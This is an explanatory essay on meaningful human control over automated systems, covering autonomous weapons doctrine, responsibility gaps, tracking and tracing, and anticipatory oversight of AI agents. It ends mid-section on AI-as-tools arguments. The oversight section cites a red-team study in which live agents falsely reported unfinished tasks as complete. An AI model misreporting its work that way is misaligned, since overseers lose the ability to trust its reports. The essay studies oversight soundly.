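# Meaningful human control over AI decisions, and whether AI systems are tools or agents

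## Where the phrase came from and what it asks

Meaningful human control is the principle that the people in charge of an automated system must direct it and understand it well enough to do so, and that somebody must answer for what it does. A signature or a click given without understanding does not count. A British campaign group introduced the phrase in 2013 in the debate about autonomous weapons, and others have since applied it to welfare decisions, hiring, cars and software that acts for its users. Human oversight is a looser term for any arrangement by which a person monitors, reviews or can stop an automated system, whether or not the arrangement works.

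An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A security light with a motion sensor works the same way. The householder decides where to hang it and when to switch it on, and the sensor then determines which passer-by sets it off. Richard Moyes, who runs the campaign group Article 36, described the weapons in much the same way to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). In his account, a commander deploys the weapon in an area, and its sensors then determine exactly where and when force is applied. Missile defences already operate this way, and Moyes does not want to ban them.

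### The British promise of "human control"

Article 36 was reacting to British military doctrine. In a note on unmanned systems, the UK Ministry of Defence (2011) described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without human approval. It said this would be "entirely legal" so long as the controlling system had properly assessed the principles of international humanitarian law, which includes duties to spare civilians and take precautions in attack. The ministry added that it had no current intention of developing such systems.

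Two years later a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, promised the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would "always" be under human control. He also said that a few naval defences could already run in automatic mode, with naval personnel setting the parameters (Parallel Parliament, *Armed Forces*, 2013).

Article 36 replied within weeks in *Killer Robots* (2013). The group welcomed the pledge but asked what it ruled out. It pointed out that nobody imagines a weapon operating without a person having set some parameters of its mission. If setting parameters is enough, every weapon would satisfy the pledge, including a drone that fires based on its own sensor readings. The ministry had given no guidance on how tightly a person must define the target, or how they must limit where and when the weapon operates, to remain in control of the attack.

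The ministry's definitions weakened the promise further. It reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand higher-level intent and match a human's understanding of a situation, and called anything that follows rules, however complex, "automated". No aircraft in service or in development met the definition of autonomous, so a government could renounce autonomous weapons and still field machines that other states would call autonomous. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, agreed with critics of a later version of the definition, since withdrawn, that it set a very high and possibly unattainable bar.

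Article 36 demanded meaningful human control over individual attacks and set three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why a given object has been suggested as a target, the objectives, and the weapon's effects in that setting. A person must start the attack by a positive act. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome.

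The demand reflects a disagreement about what the law of war is. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. The ministry described applying this rule as a problem that is hard for a machine to solve. Article 36 argued that it isn't a problem with a solution, because nothing fixes the point at which harm becomes excessive. Someone has to make a moral judgement each time, and the law works only because people make it. The ministry's view implies that good enough software would one day make the human judgement unnecessary, which Article 36's view rules out.

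Article 36's *UK "mindful of and working to define" meaningful human control* reprints the government's answer of November 2014. Ministers called the phrase "an emergent concept" and said that in practice a person assesses every target and authorises every release of weapons, even with Phalanx, a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. This is hard to reconcile with the 2011 note, in which the UK Ministry of Defence defended automatic fire by Phalanx and a similar system on the grounds that no person could respond in time. The two statements are consistent only if "authorising release" means switching the gun to automatic. By 2022 the government openly held that control can be rigorous without real-time supervision. Its answer in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about autonomous weapons* (2022) gave the example of defending a ship against hypersonic weapons.

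### Why a person at the button is not enough

In April 2016 Moyes and Heather Roff, a politics researcher at Oxford, wrote a briefing for diplomats at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons by consensus. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, start from two premises:

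1. Most people regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever.
2. A person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not exercising control in any substantive sense.

They do not argue for either premise at length, but appeal to agreement they believe already exists. The premises are still useful together. Anyone who accepts the first will want to put a person somewhere in the process, and the second rules out the easiest way to do that, which is to have someone just press a button.

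It also shows what the older vocabulary of the "loop" lacks, which Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) had applied to weapons. With a person in the loop, the system acts only when someone approves each action, as when a phone requires confirmation before deleting photographs. With a person on the loop, the system acts by itself while someone watches and can intervene, like a driver using cruise control with a foot near the brake. With people out of the loop, no one approves the system's actions or supervises them, as when a fire sprinkler in an empty building opens because its element gets hot. Governments draw these lines differently, and Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that the US directive on autonomy in weapons counts supervised systems as autonomous too.

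These terms describe a person's place in the process, but not what the person knows or how much time they have. Human Rights Watch had recognized part of this problem. It classed a weapon as fully autonomous if someone was nominally on the loop but supervised the weapon so little that they were effectively out of the loop. Roff and Moyes's button-presser is the equivalent case inside the loop, because a human commands every shot but the machine still makes the decision.

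People often end up in that position through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Bishop of Coventry gave an example from his own driving while chairing a session of the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee in May 2023. When he uses a satnav, he said, he sometimes thinks, "I'm not quite sure that is right, but I'll do it anyway".

### The elements of control

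From their premises Roff and Moyes go on to ask what strengthens human control over any technology. They name four elements, which they offer as working tools and not as a complete list:

- Predictable, reliable and transparent technology. Users can expect how it will respond, it is designed to fail without catastrophe, and an operator can find out which goals and reasoning led to an action.
- Accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology, and the context in which it will operate.
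- Timely human action, with a potential for timely intervention. Someone starts the system while the information behind that decision still holds, and there is some means of stepping in afterwards.
- Accountability to a certain standard. It falls first on the person whose action ties the system together, and then on the organisations that produce such systems.

Most of what is new since the 2013 requirements is in the first item, which concerns the machine rather than the people around it. But predictability depends partly on the environment, since a system that behaves predictably at sea may not do so in a city. In a companion paper, also from April 2016, Article 36 concluded that when environments are equally complex, people have less control over a system that operates independently over a larger area or for a longer time. This is the closest these early texts come to a measurable claim.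 It also explains why Moyes is less troubled by a missile defence system that watches a patch of sky for a known radar signature than by an aircraft that spends hours searching a wide area for targets.

The weak element is timely intervention. Roff and Moyes allow it to come from "another system, process, or human", and they allow "timely" to mean anything from picoseconds to days. No person can intervene in picoseconds, so for fast systems an automatic cut-off could meet this part of the requirement, and the only human contribution would be the decision to switch the system on. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a Dutch researcher on human-machine teams, defended something similar, which he called prior control, before the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee. Under prior control, people think through what might happen and instruct the machine for each case in advance, while they have time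 to think. But this is a form of setting parameters, which Article 36 had dismissed as plainly insufficient, and prior control can differ from it only in degree. Prior control is meaningful to the extent that the person giving the instructions could foresee what the machine would encounter and how it would behave there, so the elements concerning information and predictability have to ensure that foresight.

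None of the elements comes with a threshold. Diplomats complained that "meaningful" was vague, and Article 36 answered that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until someone specified the control required. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that the law of war already uses undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". UNIDIR also reported a more difficult objection from the analyst Paul Scharre, that many existing and uncontroversial weapons fail one set of minimum standards proposed at the CCW meeting of May 2014. This counts against that set and suggests that a strict threshold may rule out weapons nobody had thought of banning, but it leaves open whether a better threshold exists. Philosophers have since tried to develop firmer criteria, chiefly tracking (the system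 responds to the relevant human reasons) and tracing (its behaviour leads back to a person who understands it and their own responsibility for it).

The phrase spread despite its vagueness, which may have helped it. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, reports that at least nine states referred to human control at the CCW experts' meeting in 2014 and at least 27 did in 2015. The states used different adjectives to describe that control, and the wording of a treaty is still for them to decide.

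### Control over what?

Article 36 had asked for meaningful human control "over individual attacks". As the phrase spread, speakers dropped those three words, which left unclear what humans should control. UNIDIR set out the possible readings: the weapon system, its critical functions (acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets), or each attack.

The choice changes what the rule requires. For example, suppose a commander sends a loitering munition over a valley for an afternoon. This small aircraft circles, looking for targets such as air-defence radars, and dives on any it finds.

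If people must control the weapon system, then careful design and testing could be enough, and the duty falls mainly on engineers and on the officials who approve the weapon. If they must control its critical functions, someone has to take part in selecting each radar, and a munition that selects its own targets breaks the rule. If they must control each attack, the commander has to judge whether to use the munition against these radars in this valley, based on what she knows of the place that afternoon. The munition might then choose when and in what order to strike, but it would need a new human decision before flying on to the next valley. The roboticist Noel Sharkey raised before the Lords committee the possibility that a radar could be on a hospital roof. Factory testing would not reveal this, but a person confirming each target might notice, and so might a commander who knew the valley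 well.

Article 36 prefers the attack as the unit of control because the law already uses it. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions puts the duty to take precautions on the people "who plan or decide upon an attack". Human Rights Watch and IHRC combine two of the readings by asking for human control over the selection and engagement of targets in each attack, not only over whole operations.

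Nobody has settled how large a single attack can be. One attack may involve several strikes on several objects. Article 36 gives the example of a group of fighting vehicles. While the group stays within a bounded area that the commander knows, a single legal judgement may reasonably cover all of it. As the vehicles spread over a wider area, she understands the situation less well, and at some point a single judgement is no longer reasonable. The law does not say where that point lies. A state could therefore follow the wording of the rule while calling an entire campaign one attack. Article 36 proposes using the requirement of meaningful control to limit an attack to the local, tactical level. This is a little circular, since the concept of an attack was supposed to determine what control has to cover.

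Externally set limits on area and duration would remove the circularity. UNIDIR found a precedent for limiting duration in the Hague Convention of 1907, which restricted how long unanchored sea mines could stay active. UNIDIR also noted that a time limit achieves little if the system is reactivated whenever the limit runs out.

### Tools and agents

A tool is a system that people treat as an instrument, attributing its effects to whoever uses it. If someone drills through a water pipe, for example, people blame the person using the drill. An agent is a system that people treat as choosing its own actions to pursue goals, as a chess player does when she says the program is after her queen. Calling a system an agent describes its behaviour and implies nothing about consciousness or legal status. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out a series of actions for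 a user, such as choosing and paying for a flight and a hotel.

People presume that a tool's user directs it, so they hold the user responsible when something goes wrong. An agent makes choices on behalf of a person, its principal, whose control depends on how much they have delegated and whether they can still see and reverse what the agent does.

Roff and Moyes blame much of the confusion about accountability on a shift from treating weapons as tools to treating them as moral or legal agents. Article 36 saw this shift when diplomats asked whether such weapons would be able "to follow the law". The group replied that machines run a process rather than apply legal rules, and that a commander takes that process into account when deciding whether an attack is lawful.

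The classification has legal consequences. A commander is responsible for a crime she directly orders, but she is responsible for crimes her subordinates commit on their own only if she had effective control over them and failed to prevent or punish what they did. If the weapon counts as a kind of subordinate, and she could neither foresee nor stop what it did, she may escape liability. Since nobody can punish a machine, the result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Treating the weapon as a tool keeps the focus on her own decision to use it. Roff has also suggested a position between the two, comparing the weapon to the marine mammals that navies train to find mines, whose handlers are responsible for failures of training and care.

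The tool view is a proposal about how the law should treat these weapons, and adopting it would not make them easier to predict. A commander who cannot tell what the munition will strike has in practice delegated that choice, even if the munition is legally a tool. Roff and Moyes therefore tie the tool view to the requirement that a person judge every attack.

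## Philosophical accounts of what makes control meaningful

Philosophers were writing about the responsibility gap almost a decade before Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control". Most later accounts of such control are attempts to work out what kind of control would prevent that gap.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, considered learning machines of every kind, not only weapons. The argument has three steps:

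1. People hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because the maker or operator can predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns changes its behaviour as it goes, and neither its maker nor its operator can predict, even in principle, what it will do later.
3. So neither of them can fairly bear the responsibility.

Everyday judgements support the first step. If a driver has her brakes serviced according to the manual and they fail anyway, nobody blames her for the crash. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines, which leaves society with harms that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility don't cover.

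The weakest step in the argument is the inference that people aren't responsible for outcomes they couldn't predict. If the owner of a bad-tempered dog lets it loose in a playground, people hold her responsible when it bites someone because she could predict that it would, even if she couldn't predict whom. Whether there is a responsibility gap depends on whether a person has to foresee the exact event or only the kind of event to be responsible for it.

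The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous weapon that does something that would normally be considered a war crime, and asks who should be held responsible. Sparrow argues that the designers are not responsible for the weapon's choices, because they built it to choose for itself, and that nobody can punish the weapon. An army could blame the officer who sent it, but officers would then sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control". Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls this passage the classic statement of the argument.

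Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong. His conclusion depends on a moral premise that Matthias did not use, that armies may use a weapon only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. A reader who rejects that premise can accept that the responsibility gap exists and still see no reason for a ban.

The review article *Responsibility Gaps* describes a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories allow us to assign to anyone and how much we strongly feel somebody should bear. Gaps are therefore a matter of degree, and a theorist can close one either by finding more responsibility than first appeared or by arguing that we want to assign too much. The philosophers of meaningful control have the more practical aim of building systems and organisations in which the mismatch doesn't arise.

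### Guidance control

The most influential account is by the Delft University of Technology philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), whose *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* takes its idea of control from the debate about free will. Some philosophers in that debate hold that people are responsible only if they have a special power to act outside ordinary causes. Machines have no such power, so on this view handing a decision to a machine might seem to leave no one responsible for it. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, as long as they have the right kind of control over those actions.

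John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, two compatibilists, called that kind of control "guidance control" in 1998. A person has guidance control over an action when the process that leads to it meets two conditions.

The process must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, the person would recognise a strong reason to act otherwise and act on it. An agoraphobic man who sees someone outside in need of help may recognise that he ought to go out but be unable to because of his phobia.

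The process must also be the person's own. She has to see, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for them. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets this condition, because she knows that she has relied on chance and can't shift the blame to the coin. A victim of brainwashing doesn't meet it, even though he may respond to reasons very well, because the reasons are someone else's.

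Fischer and Ravizza considered only the process within a single human mind that leads to an action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this process to include machines, and ask whether the whole process responds to reasons and whether somebody owns it. When a commander launches a munition, for example, the process includes her judgement, the screen she reads and the software that picks the target. But when many people have built and used the parts of this process, it is not obvious who could own it.

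### Tracking and tracing

For responsiveness to reasons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose an officer uses a method M, such as a drone's image classifier, to find out whether P is true, where P means that children are present at the target. M tracks P if both of these hold:

- if P were false and she used M, M would not indicate P;
- if P were true and she used M, M would indicate P.

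Both statements are about what would happen, so a run of correct answers does not establish them. One image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but researchers found that it was responding to the snow in the background of most wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Tracking doesn't require perfection, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone must set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

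A controlled system must track both facts about the world and human reasons. If the people in charge had a different moral reason, the system would behave differently. Under this tracking condition, the system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software or machinery lie between a person and the final effect.

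The tracing condition replaces ownership. Among the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system, there must be at least one who

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them because of those effects and because of their own role.

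The same person has to meet both halves. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing as necessary for meaningful control but do not claim that the two together are enough.

### A car that brakes correctly

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) uses the test case of a car that steers and brakes by itself but requires its driver to stay alert. Its maker advertises the automation heavily, and the car doesn't check whether the driver is paying attention. Such a car might brake correctly for a pedestrian on a crossing while the driver, who has never learned what the system can't handle, is reading messages on her phone.

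We can't tell from the correct stop whether the car tracks the relevant reasons. If the software responds to people, it would also have braked for them on an unmarked road, and it would have driven on if the crossing had been empty. If it responds to painted stripes, it was right by luck, like the classifier that recognised snow. Even a car that tracks pedestrians well in daylight will have limits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a 2016 crash that killed the driver of a car in autonomous mode, after the system mistook a large white truck for a piece of sky. An attentive driver could compensate for such limits, because the car and driver together would still react to the truck. This driver can't, so the system tracks human reasons only as far as the software does by itself.

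The tracing condition fails more clearly. The driver may know that others will blame her for a crash, but she doesn't know what the car can do. The engineers know exactly what it can do, but they may assume the driver is responsible because the instructions tell her to watch. If no one understands both what the car can do and their own responsibility for it, the condition fails even though the car braked perfectly.

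We can still trace responsibility back to an earlier moment, hence the name "tracing". A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. If our driver was taught the system's limits and ignored them, her case is similar. If the advertising misled her, responsibility traces back to the company.

The phrase "in a position to understand" is ambiguous. A driver with an unread manual in the glovebox is arguably in a position to understand the car, and on that reading almost any product with a manual would meet the condition. But elsewhere Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat poor training and a weak sense of ownership as enough to destroy control. They want someone to be able and motivated to prevent harm beforehand, not only someone to blame later. The stricter reading, that the person must actually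 understand the system, suits that purpose, and the condition excludes little without it.

### Nobody at the switch

On this account, a person's presence is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. For example, a driverless shuttle that can't deal with cyclists can still be under control if it runs in a lane that cyclists cannot enter. The shuttle responds to every reason that is likely to arise there, and the planners who fenced the lane understand both the vehicle and their own responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore recommend separate lanes. Designers can improve control by simplifying the surroundings as well as improving the machine.

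They apply the same reasoning to weapons. The philosopher Peter Asaro and others hold that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Roorda argues instead that commanders keep control if they follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, before releasing the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can operate at a distance in space and time, but they doubt that existing procedures secure it, since a rule can require a general to assess a weapon without making her able to do so. They cite a list by the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon of what she would have to weigh before releasing the weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, whether her staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

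They also describe the opposite case, where people are present throughout but control is missing. The programmers know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, because they trust the commanders to decide well. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Although nobody is careless or malicious, no one person meets both parts of the tracing condition.

On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it. The weapon responds to her reasons, and she is culpable for the attack. They accept this result, which may seem odd, because they regard control as necessary for acceptable use but not sufficient. But it makes their phrase "relevant moral reasons" hard to pin down, since the reasons behind a war crime are relevant here only because they belong to the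 person in charge.

### From conditions to designs

In 2020 Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio made tracking more precise by sorting reasons by how close they are to the action. Proximal reasons are close to the action and narrow, such as the intention to brake now or to let this pedestrian cross. Distal reasons are further away in time and broader, such as the plan to get home safely, a professional commitment or a social norm. A self-driving car may respond to every proximal reason, merging and yielding correctly, and still drive as if its passenger wanted to get home quickly when she wanted above all to get home safely. A supervisor who judges one manoeuvre at a time could approve all of them and miss the mismatch with her plan. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) later built on the distinction between proximal and distal reasons.

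The conditions still don't tell an engineer what to build. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a group drawn mainly from engineering, computer science, philosophy and design, proposed four properties that a team could work towards:

1. The system has an explicitly defined domain of morally loaded situations in which it ought to operate, and it stays inside that domain.
2. The people and the AI have appropriate and mutually compatible representations, roughly pictures of the situation and of each other that fit together.
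3. The responsibility that a person carries matches their ability and authority to control the system.
4. Explicit links connect what the AI does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The first property extends an idea from the car industry. Carmakers specify the roads and weather in which an automated system can function, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would also specify where it ought to function. They point out that a hammer can injure a person, but that this is not an acceptable use.

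The second test case is a hiring system that scores recorded job interviews by facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice. Its makers trained it on the interviews and performance reviews of the employer's current staff. The employer sets a pass mark, but neither the employer nor the candidates receive an explanation of the scores. The system fails on the third property because the employer's ability falls short of its responsibility. It has full authority over the pass mark but can't tell whether a low score reflects a lack of creativity or an unfamiliar accent. The driver in the earlier example is in a similar position, since she has a duty to take over but lacks the knowledge to do it well.

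The researchers came up with the four properties through structured brainstorming, looking for features that might satisfy the two conditions. The resulting checklist is carefully considered, but the paper doesn't test whether systems with these properties cause less harm, or fewer harms that no one answers for.

### Assigning roles to the human

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, draw on the law and ethics of war to assign three roles to the person in control. As a "fail-safe actor", the person prevents a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians. As an "accountability attractor", she has enough control for a court to hold her criminally responsible. As a "moral agency enactor", she ensures that a moral agent rather than an artefact decides about people's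 lives.

The argument for the fail-safe role is that machines make kinds of mistakes that people would not. Researchers trying to fool image classifiers got them to mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, which no attentive soldier would do. A person might therefore catch a weapon's mistakes even if the weapon made fewer than soldiers do on average.

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that no single rule can secure all three roles for every weapon. A rule that good planning alone can satisfy would let a loitering munition search for hours while the situation below it changes. A rule against all autonomy would prohibit missile defences that hardly anyone objects to. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore adapt Noel Sharkey's scale of human control, matching its levels to a weapon's task, surroundings and way of working.

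| Level | Who does what | When the model allows it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
| L3 | A program selects targets and a person must approve them | By agreed exception, for example where planners have already chosen the target, or in deserts and on the high seas with no civilians present |
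| L4 | A program selects and attacks while a person can override it | By agreed exception, for purely defensive systems aimed at objects |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks from goals set at activation | Not allowed, unless limits on area and time are so tight that each targeting decision still leads back to a person |

States would have to agree on each exception internationally, and a weapon that no exception covers would fall under L1 or L2. Loitering, learning and swarming make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict, so they count in favour of stricter control. The levels describe who decides as well as what the hardware does. For example, if an officer fires several missiles at a specific line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, Amoroso and Tamburrini class this as L1 because she has already chosen the targets.

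The model is easier to apply than tracking and tracing, and a treaty could adopt it almost as written. But its levels again describe a person's position in the decision loop, and a person at L3 can approve targets without understanding any of them. Amoroso and Tamburrini recognize this problem and write that automation bias gets worse when a person can only override decisions a machine has already made. They ask for understandable displays, explanations of each proposed target and training in the system's limits. The quality of control therefore depends on requirements outside the scale, which also lack thresholds.

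The two accounts can lead to opposite conclusions about the same weapon. Suppose a well-trained commander releases a munition over a remote area for nine hours to find radars, knowing its limits and accepting responsibility for what it hits. This might meet both the tracking and tracing conditions. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not consider the control meaningful, because a truck carrying a radar could drive up to a school in the sixth hour and nobody could call off the strike.

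Disagreements like this lend some support to the complaint that the phrase means too many things to guide anyone. The philosopher Scott Robbins analysed the phrase word by word, and Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, cite him as saying that it has no universally accepted definition. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that the phrase names an approach to the problem, not its solution. That defence is fair in diplomacy, but an engineer or a judge will need a statute or standard that adopts one account and specifies the numbers.

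### Whose reasons, and whose responsibility?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons a system must track. They require only that the reasons be those of humans, who may include designers, programmers, legislators and policy-makers. A car that won't exceed the speed limit for a driver in a hurry tracks the legislature's reasons rather than hers, which seems right for traffic. But people who disagree about the right norms will then disagree about whether a system is under control at all. In the hiring case, an employer may want staff who resemble its present ones, while applicants want a fair hearing. An engineer can't settle by measurement which of these the software should track.

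Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, found that accounts of tracking were ambiguous about which reasons a system must track. As Baum and colleagues describe his answer, the reasons must be normative, meaning considerations that count for or against an action, and not merely whatever motivates the person in charge. But Veluwenkamp also saw a problem with reasons that apply to everyone equally, as the reason to prevent suffering might. A system that tracks such a reason isn't tracking any particular person's reason, so tracking can no longer be used to identify who is responsible. Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons come with roles. A doctor has a duty of confidentiality because of her role, so a system that respects it tracks her reasons even if the duty rests on something universal. They concede that this limits the theory to cases in which someone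 holds such a role.

The tracing condition's phrase "at least one human" also causes problems in large organisations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that organisations spread tasks over many people and technical components that affect one another, so it is hard to link any one person to a harm. A junior engineer who understood a product's flaws and felt responsible for them might satisfy the wording, even though she had no power to delay the product's release. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' third property fixes this by requiring authority as well as understanding.

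In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens answer Sparrow by proposing "blank check" responsibility, in which someone of sufficiently high standing volunteers to accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. Consent removes some of the unfairness that troubled Sparrow, since nobody forces the blame on an unwilling officer. However, it does not improve anyone's understanding of the weapon, and the person who accepts responsibility does not direct the robots, so their control is only nominal.

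Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a better answer by giving different people different duties. Their example is collision avoidance systems, which steer aircraft apart faster than pilots can react. A pilot must check beforehand, or have others check, that the system will let her do what she ought to do in an emergency. The designers have a duty to make that check possible. If she does all she can but fails because of the design, responsibility shifts to the designers. With the duties divided this way, nobody has to understand everything. Read strictly, though, tracing still requires one person with both technical understanding and a sense of responsibility, and a well-run organisation might divide even these between people.

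### Is the gap real, and is it always bad?

Johannes Himmelreich denies that commanders lose control when weapons choose their own targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini set out his definition. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give such that

- if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
- if she didn't give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

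The outcome may be probabilistic, such as a high chance of destroying the radars and a small chance of hitting something else. The definition doesn't depend on how the weapon works or who picks the targets, so autonomy alone doesn't remove control. Susanne Burri adds that a conscientious commander will use such weapons only where she can tell that the harm they do will be permissible. A commander who uses them elsewhere is responsible for what happens.

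Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that both arguments depend on a commander who can judge whether the real battlefield resembles the one she has in mind. The more crowded and changeable the battlefield is, the less confident she can be in that judgment. When something bizarre happens, she can plead that she couldn't have known, and so can the manufacturer, the programmer and the official who approved the weapon.

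One reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that a person who can't judge the situation should hold back. Morally this seems a strong reply, because releasing a weapon one can't predict is itself a choice, much like letting a dog into a playground, so someone has usually taken the risk. Amoroso and Tamburrini's case for a responsibility gap is strongest in international criminal law, which requires intent or knowledge, because being unsure what a weapon will do is not the same as knowing. They also reject the suggestion that states could pay for the damage regardless of fault. Compensation repairs a loss, while a criminal conviction declares that a person did wrong, so neither can replace the other.

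Peter Königs asks why responsibility gaps should worry us, even if they occur. One reason is that victims may find nobody who owes them compensation, an apology or even an explanation. Another is that people have less motive to check a system if they don't expect to answer for it. Insurance, inspection and a duty to explain could partly address these practical concerns without anyone being to blame.

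Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic, in that whoever makes them wrongs somebody, as when two patients need the only ventilator. Leaving such a choice to a machine could spare a doctor a burden that no one should have to carry. The argument works best when the machine's rule is public and agreed on beforehand. Even then, responsibility moves to the people who wrote the rule rather than disappearing, and the family of the patient who died can reasonably ask them why they wrote it that way.

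### Anticipatory oversight

Most of these accounts were developed for weapons and cars. Baum and colleagues, writing in September 2026, rework them for AI agents, which may carry out dozens of small actions an hour. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. If she has to approve every message, she might as well write them herself, but if she reviews only summaries at the end of the month, she learns about harm too late to prevent it.

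The harm may not be visible in any one action. Over a week the agent declines several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a full slot or a minor topic. Most of the people it turns away are students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader regards supervising students as a central duty and would have objected to the pattern. In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's terms, the agent tracked the proximal reasons and missed a distal one.

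As a remedy, Baum and colleagues propose anticipatory oversight, in which a person exercises most of her control before the agent acts. She writes a "normative agenda" that states the purposes of the work, the limits on what the agent may do, what it should consider when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must stop and hand the matter back to her. After the agent has worked for a while, she reviews what it did, notices what she forgot to specify, and revises the agenda. For example, she might add that students' requests take priority over journalists'.

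Tracking then requires, more specifically, that the agent's behaviour change when she changes the agenda. This takes restrictions built into the agent, external barriers such as sandboxes and automatic alarms, and training that makes the agent responsive to reasons. Baum and colleagues also require that she can write the agenda as reasons with exceptions rather than as a closed list of rules, that she can check the agent's record against it, and that her revisions take effect quickly.

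Tracing becomes a theory of her duties. Her role requires her to guard against certain harms, and she does this by writing and maintaining the agenda. If the agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, she must explain and justify the agenda to those affected, whether or not she was at fault. Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability and distinguish it from blame. Providers and employers have duties of their own, so several people will tend to be answerable for a harm. Baum and colleagues consider this a more manageable problem than having no one answerable.

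A duty to give reasons closes the responsibility gap partly by lowering the standard for responsibility. Sparrow wanted someone whom a court could fairly punish for a massacre, and even the strictest duty to give reasons doesn't provide such a person. The duty may be the right standard for correspondence and scheduling, but it doesn't solve Sparrow's problem for weapons.

The agenda also resembles van Diggelen's prior control, in which people instruct the machine in advance. Baum and colleagues improve on it by expecting the instructions to be incomplete and providing for their revision. But revision helps only with the next case. The student has already lost a week's supervision, and nobody can take back the manuscript. The conditions for handing back control must therefore cover actions that can't be undone, and she must think of those conditions beforehand.

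Inspection also depends on accurate records. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which testers attacked live agents and catalogued eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported a task as complete when it wasn't. Baum and colleagues keep their requirements despite these failures, and argue that if current systems can't meet them in high-risk uses, people should put off using those systems until they can.

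## Arguments for building AI as tools, and the replies

Instead of building an AI agent and overseeing it, people could build software that works out possible actions and leaves a person to carry them out.

### Karnofsky's map

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building AI as tools in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied how to make very capable AI safe. His main example, in an extract reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps. The software scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings.

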